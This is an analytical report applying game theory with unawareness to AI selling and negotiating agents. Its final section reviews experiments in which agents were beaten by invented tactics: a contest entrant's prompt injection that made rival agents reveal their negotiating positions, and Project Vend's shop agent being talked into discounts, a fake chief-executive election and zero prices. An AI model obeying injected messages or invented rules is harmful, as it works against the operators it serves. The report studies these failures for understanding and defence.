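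### Estimating the damage

Economists have also asked what it means to value something one cannot describe. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add "none of the above" to a decision maker's list of possible consequences. In their example, each of two medicines may succeed, fail or have some unforeseen effect, which gives nine combinations instead of four. They show how a person's choices can reveal how likely the person thinks an unforeseen consequence is and how much they would like or dislike it.

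Karni and Vierø interpret this "utility of the unknown" as an attitude, such as fear or excitement, so it is a poor source for v. A designer who inferred v from a language model's choices would learn how the model reacts to the unknown, but not how much money a buyer could take from the company.

The most recent of these models lets the likelihood of a surprise depend on the action. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent that chooses actions using beliefs about what causes what, and knows that those beliefs may be incomplete. They write ξ(a) for the probability that action a leads to something the agent cannot foresee, and v\* for the value the agent puts on such a surprise. If the agent has only one choice to make, the value of action a is

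ξ(a)v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected value of a if nothing unforeseen happens)

With more choices to come, the formula also counts the value of acting on what the agent learns.

In the trade example, this allows for surprises under escrow too. Suppose v\* is −20 and the chance of a surprise is 15 per cent for shipping on invoice and 3 per cent for escrow. Shipping on invoice is then worth 0.15 × (−20) + 0.85 × 10 = 5.5, and escrow is worth 0.03 × (−20) + 0.97 × 6 = 5.22. The seller should ship on invoice, even though 15 per cent is above the earlier limit of 13 per cent, which was calculated as if escrow carried no risk.

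In the paper's opening example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding cobras to collect it. The governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the bounty actually brings −5. Suppose he had suspected that the bounty could go wrong in some way he couldn't foresee, with a payoff as bad as −5. By the one-choice formula, he should still have offered it if he thought the chance of this was below 1/4, assuming that doing nothing carried no risk of surprises.

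The people who bred the cobras did so for money, but the model treats their response as a fixed effect of the bounty. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø leave games between several agents to future work, including how one agent might mislead another. For example, a buyer could behave in ways that lower the seller's estimate of ξ for shipping.

An average of past losses is also a poor estimate of v when the buyer can choose between several harmful moves. Suppose two kinds of move have surprised the seller, a false claim of breakage that left it with −2 and a full reversal that left it with −20. Using their average, −11, the seller would ship whenever q was below 4/21, or 19 per cent. But a buyer who knows both moves will choose the full reversal because it brings in more money, so the correct limit is 13 per cent. In this trade, any money the buyer takes back is the seller's loss, so the most profitable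 of these moves for the buyer is also the most harmful to the seller.

The designers would be safer basing v on the most the seller could lose. If the agent can lose only the goods it ships, v cannot be lower than −20, whichever move the buyer chooses. The designers can work this out without listing the buyer's moves, but they need a complete list of what the agent can give away. If the agent can also issue refunds, a buyer might talk it into sending $20 on top of the goods, which would lower v to −40. Safeguards such as smaller shipments can reduce the maximum loss.

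A maximum loss simplifies the question, although it gives no information about q. A seller that sets v at −20 only has to judge whether the chance of a harmful surprise is above or below 13 per cent. If it cannot judge that, it should use escrow.

### Searching for the missing move

An agent might try to find out what it is missing instead of guessing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies when this kind of search succeeds. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of one decision maker moving between states. Its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In the paper's version, the decision maker does not know all of its own actions, but it can always choose an extra action, "explore", which may reveal a new one.

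The result depends on the *discovery probability* D(1, t), the chance that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds if there is one action left to find and all earlier attempts have failed. It might rise over time for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failure leaves less of the surface to check. It might fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, because each failure makes it seem more likely that no proof exists. It stays the same for someone trying options at random.

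To see why the rate of decline matters, suppose that D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

This is always more than 1/2, so the decision maker has less than an even chance of finding the missing action, however long it searches. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) instead, the chance that all t attempts fail is 1/(t + 1), which falls towards zero as t grows. The decision maker then has a 99 per cent chance of finding the action within 99 attempts.

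The general condition concerns the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …, assuming that no single attempt is certain to succeed. If the sum is finite, no method can guarantee that the decision maker will learn to do nearly as well as if it had known all its actions from the start, even if it knows how many actions are missing and how large the best possible reward is. If the sum grows without limit, an algorithm called URMAX learns near-optimal behaviour with as high a probability as the user wants.

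URMAX explores each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches a set target. With one state and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, the target is ln 80, or about 4.4. Reaching it takes 44 attempts if each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and 121 if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1).

The time required depends on how quickly the sum grows. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) state in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* that learning in polynomial time is possible exactly when the sum grows at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of attempts. Polynomial time means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the accuracy required. They used the approach to have a humanoid robot learn to walk, and the robot found several gaits, including some that went backwards and some unlike human walking.

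These results concern actions that the decision maker itself could take. They would apply to a selling agent that has never thought of asking for a deposit but could find the idea by experimenting. They do not directly apply to a buyer's hidden moves, because the buyer decides when to reveal them.

Suppose the seller tests the buyer by shipping one item on invoice before the main order, planning to use escrow for the main order if anything goes wrong. The buyer has $30 for the main order whatever happens in the trial. A buyer who reverses the payment for the trial item gains $8. The main order then goes through escrow at $5 an item, so the buyer gets six items worth $8 each for $30. That adds a gain of $18, for a total of $26. A buyer who pays for the trial item gains only $2 from it, but can then reverse the payment for the main order and gain $40, for a total of $42. Honest and dishonest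 buyers therefore both pay for the trial item, and the seller learns nothing about the main order.

Experiments work better when both sides want the same thing. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* describes a game in which the two players always receive equal payoffs. The first player can end the game at once, for 4 each, or continue along a path that seems to lead to only 3 each. On that path, the second player has a move that the first has never thought of. If the first player suspects that there is "something" good there, it continues and discovers the move. According to the paper, once play has settled down, a player can still have such a suspicion only if it chooses not to investigate further.

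A seller can also search in ways the buyer cannot influence, such as reading the payment company's rules. Suppose that q is 10 per cent and v is −20, so that without searching the seller would ship and expect $7. Finding the harmful move before shipping would let the seller switch to escrow, leaving it $26 better off than if it had shipped and suffered the loss. A search that was certain to find the move whenever the buyer had it would therefore be worth 0.1 × $26, or $2.60. If the discovery probability fell as 1/(t + 1)², even an endless search would be worth at most half of that, or $1.30.

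## Revising the model after a surprise

Even if a seller never finds the missing move by searching, it may learn of the move when a buyer uses it and the seller loses money. In the trade with the unaware seller, the only generalised Nash equilibrium is that the seller ships and the buyer reverses the payment. Once the bank reports the reversal, the seller knows that buyers can reverse payments, so an analyst needs a different model to predict the next sale.

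### An equilibrium that lasts for one sale

In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Burkhard Schipper gives an example in which a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. If she delegates, the agent has three possible actions, but she has thought of only two. Either of those two would leave her better off than doing the job herself, so she delegates. The agent then takes the third action, which is best for him, and gets 10 while she gets 0. Schipper argues that such an outcome should not be called an equilibrium.

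All the solution concepts that Schipper surveys for games with unawareness predict this result. But learning cannot end there, because the principal has just seen an action she had never thought of and will do the work herself next time. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because rational play changes a player's view of the game. The same happens in the trade, where the seller is in the principal's position.

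The prediction for the first sale is correct despite the objection. Halpern and Rêgo describe their concept as an equilibrium in beliefs, and beliefs that are consistent with each other at the time of the sale can change after it. But an analyst who uses "ship, reverse" to forecast the next hundred sales will be right only about the first.

### From one game to the next

Schipper's alternative is to model the whole sequence of games. In a *discovery process*, the players, the physical moves and the payoffs stay the same from one game to the next, and only the players' awareness changes. The analyst gets from one game to the next as follows:

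1. Work out how the players play the current game, given what each of them is aware of.
2. For each player, find the smallest tree that contains everything the player was aware of at any point during play, including the end.
3. Write a new game in which the player has that awareness from the start, but can observe no more of the others' moves than before.

Schipper proves that the new game is always unique and depends only on the moves players actually made, so a buyer who plans to reverse but never receives a shipment reveals nothing that would change it.

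Awareness never shrinks in this model and there are finitely many possible views, so the process must eventually reach a game in which play reveals nothing new. Schipper calls this a *self-confirming game*. The trade reaches one in a single step. In the second game the seller is aware of all three runs, so it uses escrow, and neither side learns anything further.

A *self-confirming equilibrium* is a set of strategies that meets three conditions for every player:

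- The player's awareness stays the same throughout play.
- At each decision point that play reaches, the player's choice is a best response to its beliefs.
- Those beliefs agree with everything the player observes, and do not change along the way.

The original trade has no self-confirming equilibrium, because rational play violates the first condition. Schipper's main theorem is that rationalizable play of any finite game with unawareness can lead to a self-confirming game that has such an equilibrium in rationalizable strategies.

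Players can reach this point while still unaware of some moves. In a richer version of the example, the principal has an extra move that would give both players their best result, but it is available only after the agent takes a certain action. The agent is unaware of the extra move and sees a better option, so he never takes that action and never discovers the move. If he took the action once by mistake, he would discover the move, and both players would then keep choosing the path that leads to it. The principal would then never discover the agent's harmful third action. AI agents make mistakes, so an analyst who assumes rational play throughout may wrongly predict what the agents will end up knowing.

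The theorem also assumes that the same players meet each time and care only about the current game. A patient player might use one game to influence the next. In Schipper's example, a man and a woman twice choose between two concerts. The woman can also stay out, for a payoff of 2, but the man doesn't know that. She stays out the first time to show him that she can. When she gives up that option the second time, he can infer which concert she is going to, as Carl did when Rosa kept her car, so he goes there too. Schipper's model can handle this because it treats the two rounds as one longer game.

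In the trade, even a patient buyer reverses the first payment. Suppose the same buyer places ten orders. Reversing the first payment gives the buyer 40, and the nine escrow sales that follow give 18 each, for a total of 202. Paying for nine orders and reversing the tenth payment gives 9 × 10 + 40 = 130. Waiting would be better only if each escrow sale were worth less than 10 to the buyer.

### Whether play itself settles down

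The theorem shows that the players' views of the game stop changing, but their behaviour may keep changing. *Unawareness of Actions and Myopic Discovery Process in Simultaneous-Move Games with Unawareness* (Tada, 2022), a discussion paper from Chuo University, studies this behaviour in games where everyone moves at the same time. It assumes that in every round, each player chooses a best response to what the others did in the previous round.

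Tada proves that play eventually enters a set of moves that is *closed under rational behaviour*, and stays there. Such a set contains some moves for each player, and no player who expects the others to choose from it has a best response outside it. Each player's moves in the set can only be ones that player knows about, because players in this process discover other players' moves by watching but never discover new moves of their own.

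Play may keep moving around within the set. One of Tada's examples is a game in which Elena wins if the numbers of the two moves match, and Filip wins if they differ. Elena's payoff comes first:

| | Filip: f1 | Filip: f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elena: e1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Elena: e2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose that both know all the moves and have just played e2 and f2. Elena stays with e2 and Filip switches to f1. Elena then switches to e1, Filip switches back to f2, and Elena returns to e2, which brings them back to where they started. Nobody discovers anything, but their behaviour never settles. The game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random with equal odds, but this way of playing doesn't lead them to it.

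Tada uses a version of this game to argue that Schipper's existence result can fail in games with simultaneous moves. In it, Filip has never thought of e2, while Elena thinks he knows about it but believes she is unaware of it. According to Tada, they play e1 and f2 forever, with Elena wrongly expecting f1 each time. But the argument mistakenly has the Elena she thinks Filip imagines choose e2, a move that this imagined Elena is unaware of. If the imagined Elena can choose only e1, the real Elena should expect Filip to respond with f2, so she plays e2. Filip then discovers e2, and both know the whole game. The example therefore doesn't show that the result fails.

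The final outcome can also depend on the first round. In another of Tada's examples, Colin and David each overlook some moves, and their first round determines whether they settle on payoffs of 3 each or 2 each. The better outcome lasts only because each is unaware of a move of his own that would give him 5 and the other 0, so a designer who made both agents fully aware would destroy it.

Tada acknowledges that the assumption that players recognise a new move when they see it may be too strong, since a young child can listen to adults talking without understanding them. The seller might likewise see only a bank statement line reading "adjustment: −$30". It would know it had lost money but might blame a bank error and ship again.

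### What the discovery costs

If the seller does understand the report, it uses escrow from then on. The discovery costs it $26 in total, however many sales follow, because that is the difference in payoff between a reversed sale and one made through escrow.

That figure assumes the seller learns of the loss before it ships again. Schipper's model requires players to know their own payoffs when a game ends, although he mentions a counterexample in Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without immediately realising that they were harmful. Banks may report reversals weeks after a sale, and the seller keeps shipping in the meantime.

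A company may also run many copies of the same agent. If 1,000 copies do not share what they find, each has to lose $26 before it changes its behaviour. The table assumes that every buyer reverses whenever possible:

| Arrangement | Reversed sales before the change | Cost compared with escrow ($) |
|---|---|---|
| One seller, loss reported at once | 1 | 26 |
| One seller, 30 orders shipped before the first report | 30 | 780 |
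| 1,000 copies that sell one after another and share every discovery | 1 | 26 |
| 1,000 copies that share nothing | 1,000 | 26,000 |
| 1,000 copies without memory, one sale a day each, corrected after 30 days | 30,000 | 780,000 |

Sharing helps only if one copy makes the discovery before other copies ship. If all 1,000 copies ship on the same morning, they lose $26,000 even with a perfect system for sharing.

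If some buyers are honest, the cost is lower and may disappear. If 20 per cent of buyers reverse, a copy makes an average of five sales up to and including its first reversal. The four honest sales each bring $4 more than escrow would have, which reduces the average cost of the discovery from $26 to $10 per copy. If only 5 per cent of buyers reverse, the average is twenty sales. The nineteen honest ones bring $76 more than escrow would have, so the copy ends up on average $50 ahead of one that used escrow from the start.

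In that last case, the seller should keep shipping after its first loss, since invoice sales bring $8.50 on average. A seller that overreacts and moves to escrow gives up $2.50 a sale, and it may never correct the mistake, because it can't learn from escrow sales how many invoice buyers would have paid. Self-confirming equilibrium allows this mistake to persist, because it puts no conditions on beliefs about parts of the game that play doesn't reach.

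Schipper leaves out populations of players who meet at random, because each player would have to track how awareness is distributed among the others. In the trade, buyers can easily get this information, since a copy that still offers an invoice has probably not discovered reversals. Buyers who share what they know can seek out those copies one by one.

### Agents that forget, and agents that change only in retraining

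Discovery processes also assume that players remember what they have discovered. A language-model agent that starts every sale with an empty record may fully understand the reversal when the bank's message arrives, but it begins the next sale with the same two-run view. "Ship, reverse" then repeats indefinitely. This pattern is stable but is not a self-confirming equilibrium, because the seller's awareness grows during every sale and disappears afterwards.

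Someone else then has to make the discovery, such as the company's accounts department. An analyst can represent this by adding the company as a player with its own awareness level. Between sales, the company can make a move, such as writing a warning in the agent's instructions, adding an entry to a record that all the copies read, or ordering a new round of training. Until the company acts, every copy keeps playing the first game.

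A new line in the instructions can reach every copy of the agent the same day. Retraining usually takes longer to reach them all, and training on past losses might teach the agent to prefer escrow without making it aware that buyers can reverse payments. Such an agent would behave correctly in familiar sales but might miss the danger in a new payment method that buyers can also reverse. Changing only the payment method, as in the earlier test for awareness, would help show whether the agent is aware of reversals or has only learned to prefer escrow.

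### How beliefs should change

A seller that has just discovered reversals has to decide how likely they are. Bayes' rule can't help with this first step, because it only revises probabilities that the seller already has. The best-known alternative is *reverse Bayesianism*, which Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. As Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, summarise it, a person who becomes aware of something new should keep the relative likelihoods of the events they already had in mind. If P gives the old probabilities and P* the new ones, then for any two old events E and F,

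P*(E)/P*(F) = P(E)/P(F)

Suppose the seller used to assign probabilities of 80 per cent to prompt payment and 20 per cent to late payment. If it now assigns reversals a probability of 20 per cent, prompt and late payment must share the remaining 80 per cent in the old ratio of four to one, which makes 64 and 16 per cent. If the seller later learns that this buyer cannot reverse, its probabilities return to 80 and 20 per cent by Bayes' rule.

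The rule gives no basis for the 20 per cent assigned to reversals. Chakravarty and colleagues point out that it leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. The seller's decision depends on the probability of a reversal, since shipping is worthwhile only if it is below 2/15.

A discovery can also show that something the seller believed possible is impossible. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extends the original theory to allow for this.

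A more basic objection is that a discovery may be evidence about possibilities the agent already knew of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, cite Anna Mahtani, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, as arguing on these grounds that the rule cannot hold in general. Suppose a buyer in the trade asks for an invoice at $6 an item, even though escrow costs only $5, and hasn't said whether they will pay by card or bank transfer. The seller finds the request odd but thinks card and transfer are equally likely. It then discovers that buyers can reverse card payments but not transfers. The odd request now makes sense if the buyer intends to pay by card, so card should become more likely than transfer, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the two equally likely.

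Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction on the rule gives the right results. She holds that the right answer depends on the attitudes people are already disposed to have towards propositions they are unaware of.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that a person first has to work out how the new possibility fits in with the old ones, and only then extend their probabilities to it. The seller's figures show why the first step matters. The split into 64, 16 and 20 per cent treats a reversal as an alternative to both prompt and late payment. But a buyer has to pay before they can reverse, and a buyer who plans to reverse may well pay promptly to avoid suspicion. If all reversals come from buyers the seller would have counted as paying promptly, then 60 per cent of buyers pay promptly and do not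 reverse, 20 per cent pay promptly and reverse, and 20 per cent pay late. Both splits keep a ratio of four to one, but in the first it holds between prompt and late payments that are not reversed, and in the second between all prompt payments and late ones.

The second answer keeps the old probabilities but splits one of them among more finely described possibilities. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that awareness growth in general consists in drawing such finer distinctions, and that orthodox Bayesianism can therefore accommodate it without a new rule.

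The revision also depends on who raised the new possibility. In Francetich and Schipper's contract model, a supplier may mention cost levels that are new to the principal. The principal then considers which types of supplier would have had a reason to mention them and rules out the others. She keeps the old ratios between probabilities only for the types that remain.

Suppose a buyer mentions reversals to a seller that was unaware of them, and the seller switches to escrow. An honest buyer gains $8, because escrow is worth $18 to them and a paid invoice only $10. A buyer who was planning to reverse loses $22. By this reasoning, the seller should conclude that a buyer who mentions reversals is honest. But if it then ships on invoice after all, dishonest buyers can safely mention reversals too, and the conclusion no longer follows. A seller should therefore be careful about treating a counterparty's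 warning as a sign of good faith.

### Giving a value to an unfamiliar state

Agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) face a related problem. Many keep a table of *values*, which estimate how much reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. When an agent reaches a state it has never conceived of, the table has no entry for it. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose starting the new entry at the average value of the states the agent already knows, which they see as respecting the agent's complete lack of knowledge about the new state.

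The average is also meant to keep the estimates in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm at least as high as the true values, so that the algorithm keeps trying an option until there is good evidence that another is better. An average could be too low for this, so they add a "homeland condition", under which an unknown state is, with high probability, worth no more than the average known one. They also show that the guarantee can fail if the agent starts with any smaller fraction of the average.

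Their main result limits the agent's *regret*, the total reward that it loses while learning compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. With S states, A actions, H steps in each attempt and T attempts, regret grows no faster than

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

apart from logarithmic factors. The last term is the price of not knowing all the states in advance. Because the total grows more slowly than T, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

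The result depends on a second assumption, that whatever the agent does, it has at least a small fixed chance of landing in any state next. Zhu and colleagues use this to show that the agent will probably have seen every state within √T attempts. The assumption doesn't fit a buyer. Over 10,000 sales, it implies that the seller will probably have met a reversal within the first 100, but a buyer who is waiting for one large order can avoid a reversal in all 9,999 others.

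The average is also a poor forecast when an opponent has chosen the state. Before its first reversal, the seller knows two outcomes, worth 6 and 10, so it would start the new one at 8. The true value is −20, so a seller that used 8 as a prediction would be wrong by $28. The homeland condition still holds, because it only requires the true value to be no higher than the average. The first observed loss would correct the entry, but the algorithm adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried, so the seller might ship several more times before giving up on invoices, at a cost of $26 each time.

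With a partner, the average can instead be too low. In Halpern and Rêgo's opening example, A knows of outcomes worth 1 and 0 to it, which average 0.5, but B has a move unknown to A that gives A 2. B chooses that move for its own benefit, and A happens to benefit too. The homeland condition fails here, and an agent that relied on it could undervalue what its partner can offer.

An unfamiliar state that arises by chance may well resemble the average, but if a counterparty caused it, the agent should first ask what the counterparty gained. In the trade, every dollar that the buyer takes back comes from the seller, so an unfamiliar state that the buyer chose is probably worse than average for the seller.

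### Commitments made before the discovery

So far, the seller has been free to change its behaviour after a discovery. An agent that has committed to a plan may not have that freedom, but there can be good reasons to commit. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Macé and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems will be under pressure to commit in this way early, before they have thought of everything that matters. They use Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's forest of trees to study what should happen when a committed agent's awareness grows.

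The agent, Alice, is *updateless*, meaning she follows the plan that was best to adopt at the outset, even if something she sees later makes another action look better. Her rival moves first but can predict her plan perfectly. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the rival swerves, −1 if she swerves and the rival dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

A normal rival responds to Alice's plan. If she plans to dare whatever happens, the rival swerves and she gets 0. If she plans to swerve when the rival dares, the rival dares and she gets −1. There may also be "crazy" rivals, who dare whatever she plans. If p is the probability of meeting one, always daring gives Alice −10p on average, while planning to swerve when the rival dares always gives her −1, so she should be willing to swerve only if p is above 1/10.

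Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy rivals. She plans always to dare, and expects every rival to swerve. When a rival dares anyway, it occurs to her that some rivals might be crazy. Macé and colleagues compare two responses. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. An *open-minded* agent asks what probabilities it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now, and switches to the plan that would have been best under those probabilities. If Alice decides that p should have been 20 per cent, she swerves:

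| Rival | Alice always dares | Alice swerves once she is aware of crazy rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | −1 |
| Crazy | −10 | −1 |
| Average if p is 20 per cent | −2 | −1 |

The first row shows the drawback of being open-minded. A normal rival who predicts that Alice will be open-minded has a reason to dare, because daring makes her think of crazy rivals and swerve.

Macé and colleagues also define a compromise, in which the agent reconsiders unless doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, the compromise requires Alice to keep daring, so she loses 2 on average instead of 1. No plan is both unexploitable and best by her revised probabilities. They prefer the open-minded plan, even though rivals can sometimes exploit it, because an agent that accepts its new probabilities has no good reason to follow a plan that does worse under them. The agent also can't always stick to its old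 plan, since a newly discovered rule might forbid an action the plan requires.

Critics can object that the point of a commitment is that nobody can undo it. Alice's open-mindedness does lower her payoff by 1 whenever she meets a normal rival, who would have swerved if she had been unable to reconsider. But it leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. If she had known about crazy rivals from the start and had put p at 20 per cent, she would also have planned to swerve, and normal rivals would have dared against her too.

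Another worry is that instead of racing to commit first, agents could race to do outrageous things their rivals have never considered, hoping the rivals will then give in. Part of the answer is that a rival's daring only makes Alice aware that the rival could be crazy. She does not treat it as evidence that the rival is crazy, and instead estimates how likely this should have seemed before the game began. If her estimate is 2 per cent, she keeps daring, and a normal rival who predicts this will swerve.

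Alice could also have allowed for "some other kind of rival" from the start, much as a suspicious seller can add a virtual move to its game. This might have stopped her from making a bad commitment, but she would still need to decide what to do once she thought of crazy rivals in particular.

Macé and colleagues do not settle when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded. They suggest it might do so if reconsidering took too much computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences it does not endorse now, or if other agents responded better to a fixed plan because it was easier to predict.

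They also take the method for setting the new probabilities as given, although it can affect whether a rival can exploit Alice. One simple rule treats all the possibilities one is aware of as equally likely. Under that rule, Alice gives crazy rivals a probability of 1/2 as soon as she thinks of them. This is far above 1/10, so any normal rival who can bring them to her attention will make her swerve. If she instead estimates how often such rivals would arise, for example by considering what kinds of training or competition produce them, a rival can exploit her only if her estimate is above 1/10.

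## Comparing the model with what AI agents did

Researchers and companies have recorded many AI agents losing to tactics their developers had not prepared for. None of the groups discussed below analysed its results as a game with unawareness, so the comparisons with the theory are this report's own. According to the theory, an unaware agent's losing choice should be the best one in the game it believed it was playing, and the choice should change once the agent learns what it missed. Such records can contradict either prediction.

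### Bad offers that the seller could refuse

In an experiment at Microsoft, described in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had one agent sell coffee beans to another, with the same stock, budget and valuations as in the trade example. Over five turns, the agents could make an offer or counter-offer, accept, or walk away. Neither side could reverse a payment, so the seller could lose money only by accepting less than the $4 each bean was worth to it. When GPT-5 played both sides 1,000 times without special instructions, it never agreed to a deal that left either side worse off.

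To give the buyer odd tactics, the researchers then had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles and turn each into about 12 ways of negotiating, about 30,000 in total. In one tactic, based on an article about activation functions, a component of neural networks, the buyer claims that its wallet software is mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean. In another, the buyer cites a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price at $2. Against GPT-5 buyers with such tactics, the seller lost money in 0.2 per cent of interactions when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5 per cent on GPT-5, and 17.1 per cent on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

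Suppose the buyer cites the fake convention and offers $20 for all ten beans. The seller loses $20 if it accepts and nothing if it walks away. It may never have come across an invented treaty, but it knows it can accept or walk away, and even a real price cap would not oblige it to sell. Walking away is therefore the best response whether or not the seller has thought of the tactic. The theory predicts no losses here, so a seller that accepts has chosen badly between options it knew about.

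A few of the tactics fit the theory better. One buyer claims that a climate crisis is about to make the beans worthless. If the seller believes this, selling at $2 is better than keeping the beans, so accepting is a best response in the game it thinks it is playing. The seller might believe the claim because it has never considered that a buyer could invent a crisis, or it might have considered this and trusted the buyer anyway. The second explanation seems more likely for models trained on many accounts of lying, and the sellers did resist familiar tricks such as appeals to authority.

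Huang and colleagues suspect instead that the odd stories fell outside anything the models had learned to resist, so models trained to be helpful went along with them. A simple test would be to warn the seller that buyers may invent stories about laws, payment systems and future prices. The losses should then stop if unawareness caused them, but continue if the seller goes along with stories even when it knows they could be false.

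Unawareness describes the people who set up the agents better than it describes the agents. A company that writes rules for its agent can prohibit only the tactics it can imagine, and asking a language model for ideas may not help much. When Huang and colleagues asked models directly for manipulative tactics, the models gave familiar ones, such as extreme opening prices. If the analyst adds the company as a player that moves first by writing the agent's rules, the company is the unaware player.

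The low loss rates for the two larger models are averages over all the tactics, but a real buyer who finds a tactic that works can keep using it. On the other hand, GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may handle these stories better.

### Messages that work as instructions

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The overall ranking rewarded agents for both the value they claimed for themselves and the impression they left on the other side.

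One entrant's agent sent messages designed to work as instructions to the other side's language model, a technique called prompt injection. The messages got other agents to reveal their negotiating positions, which the agent then used to press for better terms. It claimed more value than any other agent in the contest, but the agents it dealt with rated it in the bottom 4 per cent, which ruined its overall ranking.

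If the other entrants thought of messages only as offers and arguments, their view of the game lacked this move. The theory then predicts that an entrant who knows the move will use it and that the others will not protect their agents against it, which is roughly what happened. The overall winner had safeguards to stop other agents from accessing its plans. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left.

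The same results could have occurred if the other entrants knew of prompt injection but thought it unlikely, or did not know how to stop it. The entrants filled in questionnaires about their personalities and attitudes before the contest. A question about which tactics they expected would have helped separate these explanations.

The theory is less useful for modeling the agents themselves. An agent that reveals its limits because a message told it to has not compared payoffs in any game, real or imagined. An analyst can still model this case by treating the injected message as a move that also determines the agent's reply. The agent then has no choice to make at that point, and the players whose awareness matters are the people who could have protected it.

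Prompt injection may also work less often now. In earlier experiments that Huang and colleagues describe, it worked against models such as GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the same attacks.

Most of the contest's other findings involve moves that every entrant knew. Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but claimed less in each one, while assertive agents claimed more. An analyst can study these patterns with ordinary game theory.

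### A shopkeeper whose customers kept finding new tricks

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent runs a small shop for the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chooses the stock, sets prices and talks to customers. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, built the system and restocks the shelves.

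In the first phase, the shop lost money. Anthropic reported that customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and that it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. None of this required a move Claudius had not thought of. Shopkeepers expect customers to ask for discounts, and the customer who wanted the soft drink wasn't trying to trick Claudius.

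Claudius also didn't stick to what it learned. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In a discovery process, a player that has learned something stays aware of it. Claudius may have lost the lesson, since its full history was too long for the model to process and it relied on notes, or it may have remembered the lesson and ignored it.

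For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better records of its customers and costs, and let it collect payment before ordering goods. Anthropic also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic considers the new procedures among the most effective changes, but it adjusted the system throughout the phase, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

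Anthropic also added a second agent to act as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. One would expect this result from the theory, because a supervisor can point out a missing possibility only if it is aware of it.

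Customers pressed for discounts less often in the second phase, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The chief executive cancelled the plan at once.

This is the closest fit among the shop's failures. The contract looked reasonable in a game without the law, and one new fact changed the decision. But the agents had missed a legal consequence, not a move by the customer. The underlying model may also have been able to describe the law if asked, in which case the agents had the concept but didn't attend to it.

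Another incident is harder to classify. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this and, after further suggestions, announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in. Claudius may never have considered that someone could invent votes, or it may simply have trusted the employee.

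After months of this, Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. Their three-week trial began in mid-November 2025, according to the newspaper's account, which To Vima also carried. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that reporters had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes" (quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*). In another episode, a reporter cited a fake company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero (quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested*, 2025). The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red (Toohey, *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, 2025).

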